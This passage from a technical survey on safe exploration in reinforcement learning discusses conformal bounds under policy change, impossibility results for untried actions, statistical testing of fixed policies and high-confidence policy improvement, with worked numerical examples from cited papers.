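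Upadhyay concedes in a remark that the interpretation depends on how closely disagreement follows the residuals, and cites a 2019 study of supervised learning by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues as support. Diaz-Bone and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the calibration of such methods is sensitive to changes in the data. Both readings can be right, because disagreement can rise on unfamiliar data and still rise too little.

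Like the ensemble methods, UNIQ subtracts a margin of $\kappa\sigma$ from its value targets. This margin does not include the threshold $\hat{q}$, and the designer chooses $\kappa$ separately for each task. The guarantee for the residuals holds only at the moment of calibration, because the networks continue to change. Upadhyay reports that the threshold takes about 300,000 training steps to settle.

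The threshold seems useful for putting different tasks on a common scale. Without it, the score fell from 59.3 to 16.1 on one data set for a hopping robot, and by 1 to 7 points on three others. These figures come from a single random seed. In the main comparison, Upadhyay reports an average of 85.2 on nine data sets, against 81.6 for implicit Q-learning. But in that table the full method scores 101.6 on the same hopping data, not 59.3, and the caption refers to best scores. The two tables apparently measure different things, so the advantage over published results may be smaller than it seems. All of these scores measure reward, and Upadhyay does not test how often the value estimates are too high.

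### A policy that changes its own data

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new case is equally probable. Random draws from a fixed data set satisfy this, as do separate episodes under a fixed policy. Consecutive steps of one episode generally do not, because each state depends on the one before.

Each time a learning agent's policy changes, the held-out cases used to set the margin stop matching the cases the agent meets. Suppose the held-out cases come from a cautious policy that stays in the open, where the critic underestimates costs by at most 3, and the designer adds a margin of 3. The agent then learns that a route beside a hazard earns more reward. If the critic underestimates costs there by 10 and the new policy spends half its time there, the estimate plus the margin covers the true cost only 50% of the time,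 although it still covers 100% of the held-out cases.

The bounds can cause the change. Prinster and colleagues explain that conformal methods can provide valid intervals for any fixed policy, but an agent that uses these intervals to select its policy loses the guarantee. The selected policy then depends on random errors in the calibration data, as in the 20-action problem.

One remedy is to give more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new policy's behavior. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a recorded action, that case counts double. The agent can compute this ratio because it has both policies. For a sequence of actions, however, the ratios multiply. If each of the 345 actions in the earlier example is 10% more likely under the new policy, the sequence gets a weight of about $10^{14}$, and a single recorded sequence can outweigh all the others. An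 action that the old policy never took has no cases to reweight, so this method gives no information about the unvisited corridor.

Prinster and colleagues limit the ratio between a new policy's action probabilities and those of a known safe policy, and use data from the safe policy to choose the limit. With a limit of 2, if the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time, the new policy can take it at most about 2% of the time. Their method has a guarantee for finite data, provided that the environment itself does not change. However, the agent cannot move far from behavior already known to be safe.

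*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) enlarges the safety margin for robots that move among other agents, whose paths change in response to the robot's policy. After each update, the new safety distance is the old conformal threshold plus the largest change that the update could cause in the other agents' paths. If the threshold is 2 m and the paths can shift by 0.5 m, the robot keeps 2.5 m away. This restores a high-probability guarantee, but it requires knowing how strongly the other agents can react.

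The threshold can also adapt as errors occur. In online conformal prediction, the program updates it after every case by

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[\text{bound failed}] - \delta\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the indicator is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$, a failure raises the threshold by 0.95 and a success lowers it by 0.05, so it stays level if one bound in 20 fails. This controls the long-run failure rate without exchangeability. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) combines the idea with SafeOpt to keep the rate of unsafe trials below a chosen level, though the part of its guarantee that relies on earlier data still assumes exchangeability after reweighting. The threshold rises only after a bound has failed. With a cost critic, the program also has to wait until the later costs have occurred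 before it can tell whether a bound failed, and the agent continues to act on the old threshold in the meantime.

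## What can be guaranteed without regularity assumptions

Like online conformal prediction, any method that assumes nothing about how costs vary between states must either avoid untried actions or accept the failures that reveal which of them are harmful.

### Two environments that fit the same data

Suppose a delivery robot has used one corridor for 1,000 episodes, earning a reward of 1 each time without an accident. It has never entered a second corridor. Two environments fit this record equally well:

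- In the good environment, the second corridor is a harmless shortcut that earns 10 per episode.
- In the bad environment, it ends in a stairwell, and the fall destroys the robot.

Both environments produce the same observations with the same probabilities until the robot enters the second corridor, so the robot enters with the same probability $p$ in both, whatever its learning algorithm. It falls with probability $p$ in the bad environment and misses the shortcut with probability $1-p$ in the good one. An algorithm that limits the risk of a fall to 1% must therefore miss the shortcut at least 99% of the time in the good environment.

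More data from the first corridor does not help, because both environments produce the same data there. A larger ensemble does not help either. A pessimistic margin only changes $p$, since the robot stays out if the margin is large and goes in if it is small.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related problem, called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Fiedler and colleagues likewise state that no algorithm can solve the safe bandit problem without additional assumptions.

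*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a stronger result for agents that must eventually do as well as possible in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying every behavior, because however often it has tried one, some environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after one more try. If each try of some behavior carries a 0.1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 0.005%. Assuming the true environment does not itself offer near-maximal reward forever, the agent will eventually be destroyed or lose access to anything that could destroy it, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation.

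### Premises that break the tie

To do better, the designer has to rule out one of the two environments or make the bad one less harmful. Several premises can do this:

- *Smoothness.* If a tried action at a distance of 0.1 costs 2, and costs change by at most 50 per unit of distance, the untried action costs at most 7.
- *A known norm.* SafeOpt's limit $B$ has a similar effect.
- *A known model.* With a floor plan and the robot's dynamics, a program can predict the fall without a trial.
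- *A known similarity.* *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) gives the example of two tightropes on which the same action changes the agent's position in the same way. Practice on one then provides information about the other.
- *A mentor.* Someone who knows the building can show the robot which corridor to take.

A safe fallback policy works differently, because it reveals nothing about the second corridor. It always gives the robot a safe option, and under a budget on expected cost it can also pay for some exploration. If the fallback costs $d_b$, the budget is $d$ and no episode can cost more than $C$, the agent may run an unknown policy with probability

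$$p = \frac{d - d_b}{C - d_b}.$$

With a fallback cost of 5, a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the agent would try the unknown policy in about 2% of episodes, and its expected cost would stay within the budget even if every step of that policy were unsafe. This approach does not work for a fall that destroys the robot, because the acceptable probability of such a fall may be close to zero and the robot cannot learn from it.

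Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show that an agent can avoid violations entirely with high probability if it knows a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. If it knows only that such a policy exists, their algorithm keeps the total violation below a fixed limit but does not eliminate it.

### Edges, contact and binary costs

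Smoothness often fails where safety matters most. A gripper 0.1 mm from a glass exerts no force on it, but can crack it after closing a fraction of a millimeter more. A robot with a wheel 1 cm from a stair edge is as stable as one in the middle of the landing, but it falls if the wheel goes 1 cm past the edge. A binary failure signal jumps from 0 to 1, and it is 0 everywhere a cautious agent has been.

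Random disturbances can make the *expected* cost smooth even if the outcome is not. Suppose the wheel ends up at its intended position plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The probability of falling then changes by at most 0.4 per centimeter. If the tolerated risk is 2%, this bound lets the agent move only 0.5 mm towards the edge from a position known to have zero risk. The smoothness assumption is now correct, but the constant is so large that the agent can hardly explore.

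Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that smoothness can also be insufficient when the agent has to act for a long time. In their worst case, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two actions or asks a mentor who is always right. The proof divides the interval into sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and advice about one section doesn't help the agent work out which action is safe in the others.

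With 10,000 sections and a risk that changes by at most 1 per unit, a wrong action causes catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. If the agent acts a million times and asks for advice 1,000 times, it gets no advice in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000. In general, if the agent asks for advice in a vanishing share of steps, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

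The same paper has a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. The agent mostly follows what it has learned and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Its extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero at a rate of about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ for $T$ steps and $n$ input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving this extra risk takes about two million times as many steps. The 2025 paper extends the approach to sequential problems with irreversible errors. However, no algorithm succeeds for all such simple classes if the slightest deviation from the mentor can be fatal, so that smoothness fails completely.

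Some violations are unavoidable even in problems with finitely many states. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) counts violations at every step instead of averaging over episodes. It proves that an algorithm whose average loss of reward always goes to zero must incur violations of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in some problem, where $S$ is the number of states and $T$ is the length of training. For 100 states and a million steps, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants. DOPE can avoid violations because the designer gives it a safe baseline policy and the budget limits only the expected cost of an episode.

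### Which errors get corrected

If the agent underestimates an action's cost, it tries the action and learns the true cost, possibly by violating a constraint, but if it overestimates the cost, it avoids the action and collects no data that could correct the estimate.

Suppose a robot can choose among 40 routes, and the cost limit is 25. Half the routes truly cost 20 and half cost 30, and each estimate is 10 too high or 10 too low. The table shows which routes the robot tries with different margins. Each row represents ten routes.

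| True cost | Estimate | No margin | Margin of 6 | Margin of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (safe) | 10 | tries | tries | avoids |
| 20 (safe) | 30 | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| 30 (unsafe) | 20 | tries | avoids | avoids |
| 30 (unsafe) | 40 | avoids | avoids | avoids |

Without a margin, the robot exceeds the limit on ten routes early in training and then drops them. It avoids ten safe routes indefinitely because it never measures their cost. After training, the robot stays within the limit and its estimates for the routes it uses are accurate, so testing those routes would not reveal the errors in its estimates for the safe routes it avoids.

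Real agents can correct some overestimates. A neural network may generalize from similar actions, and a policy with some randomness occasionally takes an action estimated to be dangerous. COX-Q is designed to try actions on which its critics disagree. But some of the actions that look dangerous are, so trying them can also cause violations.

Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal Bayesian agent may stop exploring. In their example, one action always earns 0.5. Another earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, and the agent initially gives a 50% chance that this change never comes. Early on, the second action is worth trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the remaining chance of success is only about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the known action, so the agent never tries again and would miss the higher reward even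 if the change came at step 101.

Deliberate pessimism makes this effect stronger. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that plans for the worst among several plausible models. One of these models may predict that an event that has never happened would reduce all later rewards to zero. No data can refute this model until the event happens, so the agent keeps avoiding the event or defers to a mentor.

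### Guarantees under stated assumptions

Designers can still prove safety under explicit assumptions, as several recent papers do. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every policy used for exploration is safe with probability at least $1 - T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of iterations. With 1,000 iterations, an overall probability of 99% requires $\delta = 0.00001$. The theorem requires five assumptions, plus conditions on the algorithm's settings. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the agent runs only a known safe policy until it has a reliable estimate of how far that policy's cost lies below the limit.

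*SafeAdapt* (2026) gives a safety guarantee for a deep neural network that adapts to a new task. The method starts from a list of safety-critical states in the original task and the safe actions in each. As long as the network's weights stay within a certified region, its most probable action in every listed state is safe. The guarantee holds throughout adaptation, but it doesn't cover random exploratory actions, states missing from the list or dangers that occur only in the new task.

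Average compliance after training is a weaker claim. It requires measurable costs, an update that keeps responding to them, and enough training for the policy to settle. Earlier algorithms that Liu and colleagues cite allow a total violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ in $K$ episodes. Ignoring constants, the total is 100 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.01 per episode. The average goes to zero even though the total keeps growing, which is acceptable only if each violation does limited harm.

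### Testing a fixed policy

A statistical test can bound a policy's failure rate without assumptions about the critic or the smoothness of costs. The designer freezes the policy, runs $n$ independent episodes and counts failures. If each episode fails with probability $q$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is 4.9%, so 300 episodes without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 1% with 95% confidence.

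*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same calculation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After $n$ operations without the complication, the upper limit for its risk is $3/n$ when $n$ is above 30. A surgeon with 30 such operations therefore cannot exclude a complication rate of nearly 10%.

The result holds only for conditions like those in the test. If all 300 episodes use the same room, they provide little evidence about other rooms. The test can also cause the harm it is meant to detect, since a policy with a 1% failure rate fails three times in 300 episodes on average. Even a policy with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure.

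The count of clean episodes has to restart when the policy changes. A policy update may send the robot into the second corridor for the first time, and 300 clean episodes in the first corridor give no evidence about safety in the second. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) applies statistical bounds to deep policies by sampling trajectories, and its bounds also apply to the policy at one training step.

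Repeated testing gives unsafe policies more chances to pass. If a designer tests 20 unsafe policies with a 5% error rate per test, at least one error is likely, as with the 20 cost bounds in the previous section. To keep the total error below 5%, the designer could allow 0.25% per test. Each policy would then need about 600 clean episodes, or 12,000 for all 20. Deep methods typically update the policy thousands of times, so this testing is practical only for selected versions, such as the one the designer intends to deploy.

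### High-confidence policy improvement

In some cases, a designer can test a new policy on recorded data without running it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use this procedure:

1. The program puts a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to find one candidate policy.
3. It weights each test episode by how much more or less likely the candidate is to take the recorded actions than the policy that produced them.
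4. From the weighted rewards it computes a lower bound on the candidate's expected reward, with confidence $1-\delta$.
5. If the bound meets the designer's minimum, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The search in step 2 can use any method, including a badly calibrated critic, because the guarantee comes entirely from the test. The search must not use the test data. If the program tested two policies on the same data and returned one that passed, the error probability could be as high as $2\delta$.

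The procedure is cautious in the corridor problem. If the recorded robot never entered the second corridor, a candidate that always enters it gives every recorded episode a weight of zero. Its estimated reward is zero, so it fails the test. This works because Thomas and colleagues rescale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so zero is the lowest possible value. If the method were applied directly to costs, zero weights would make the candidate look harmless, so a designer should apply it to the maximum cost minus the actual cost.

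Thomas and colleagues compared three 95% bounds on samples from a skewed distribution. The bound that needs no assumption about the distribution's shape was never wrong in 100,000 trials, which shows how conservative it is. A *t*-test and a bootstrap method give tighter bounds but rely on approximations, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use them "semi-safe". All three bounds assume that the environment does not change over time.

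The program can repeat the procedure as new data arrives, but the chance of error accumulates. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the probability of at least one error in $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

A related approach, baseline bootstrapping, needs no separate test. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) explains that the new policy must copy the recorded behavior wherever the data leaves too much uncertainty.

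### Versions for deep networks

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a held-out test to language models. A cost model, trained on human judgments of which of two responses is more harmful, scores each response. During training, the language model has to satisfy

$$\operatorname{mean}(C) + K \cdot \operatorname{SD}(C) \le \tau,$$

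where $C$ is the cost score and $\tau$ the limit. A *t*-test on separate prompts then decides whether the program returns the model.

The constraint resembles the ensemble bound, but here the multiplier $K$ is derived. The standard deviation measures how much costs vary between responses. The basic formula for $K$ is a *t*-value divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses, because the random error of an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, $K$ is about 0.05. Chittepu and colleagues increase it somewhat because training evaluates the same data repeatedly. Each response counts as a single action with an immediate cost, so bootstrapping errors do not arise.

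In tests on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method reportedly produced safe models with high probability. "Safe" here means that the cost model's average score is within the limit. A model can therefore pass despite giving a few very harmful responses if its other responses score low enough, and the test cannot detect harm that the cost model misses. The cost model's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged but could reverse the test result, so the designer has to establish separately which score counts as acceptable.

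*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) instead limits how much an update can reduce a deep policy's expected reward. Its theorem requires a smooth learned model of the environment with small prediction errors in the situations the old policy encounters. It also requires every action's probability to grow by less than a factor of $1/\gamma$, which is an increase of about 1% when $\gamma = 0.99$. An action that the old policy took with probability 0.1% can therefore rise only to about 0.101%.

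The numerical guarantee is weak for long episodes. If probabilities grow by at most 0.5%, episodes last 1,000 steps on average, and the model predicts transitions perfectly and rewards to within 0.001, the theorem still allows an error of about 300. That is larger than the discounted total itself, which cannot exceed 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. In practice, the algorithm discourages large policy changes but does not strictly prevent them. It matched or exceeded PPO on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, which is good evidence that the training method works but does not test the guarantee.

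### The case for heuristic pessimism

Proofs of safety also have drawbacks. Even with a valid bound and the correct norm, almost a third of SafeOpt's runs never started. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that other safe exploration methods assume a default safe controller, knowledge of all unsafe states or a function that indicates whether a state is safe. Where none of these exists, an agent with a heuristic margin may still be much safer than one without. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also note that people and animals regularly fail and learn from it.

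The experiments support this defense. The conservative critic cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods, and Wu and colleagues saw far more violations when they removed their ensemble margin. In the example with 40 routes, a margin of 6 prevents every violation even though some of the estimates are still not upper bounds.

In a simulator, a crash requires only a restart, so a designer can try several margins, accept the failures and test the finished policy separately. Pessimism then makes the policy more likely to pass, as in the method of Chittepu and colleagues, and the test provides the statistical guarantee. This is a sensible approach that does not require the critic's margin to be a valid bound.

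The defense is weaker if the agent continues to learn where errors are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet situations after deployment that their training did not include. A test in a simulator also bounds the failure rate only in that simulator. If the simulated building has no stairwell, 300 episodes without a failure give no evidence about whether the robot will fall down a real one.
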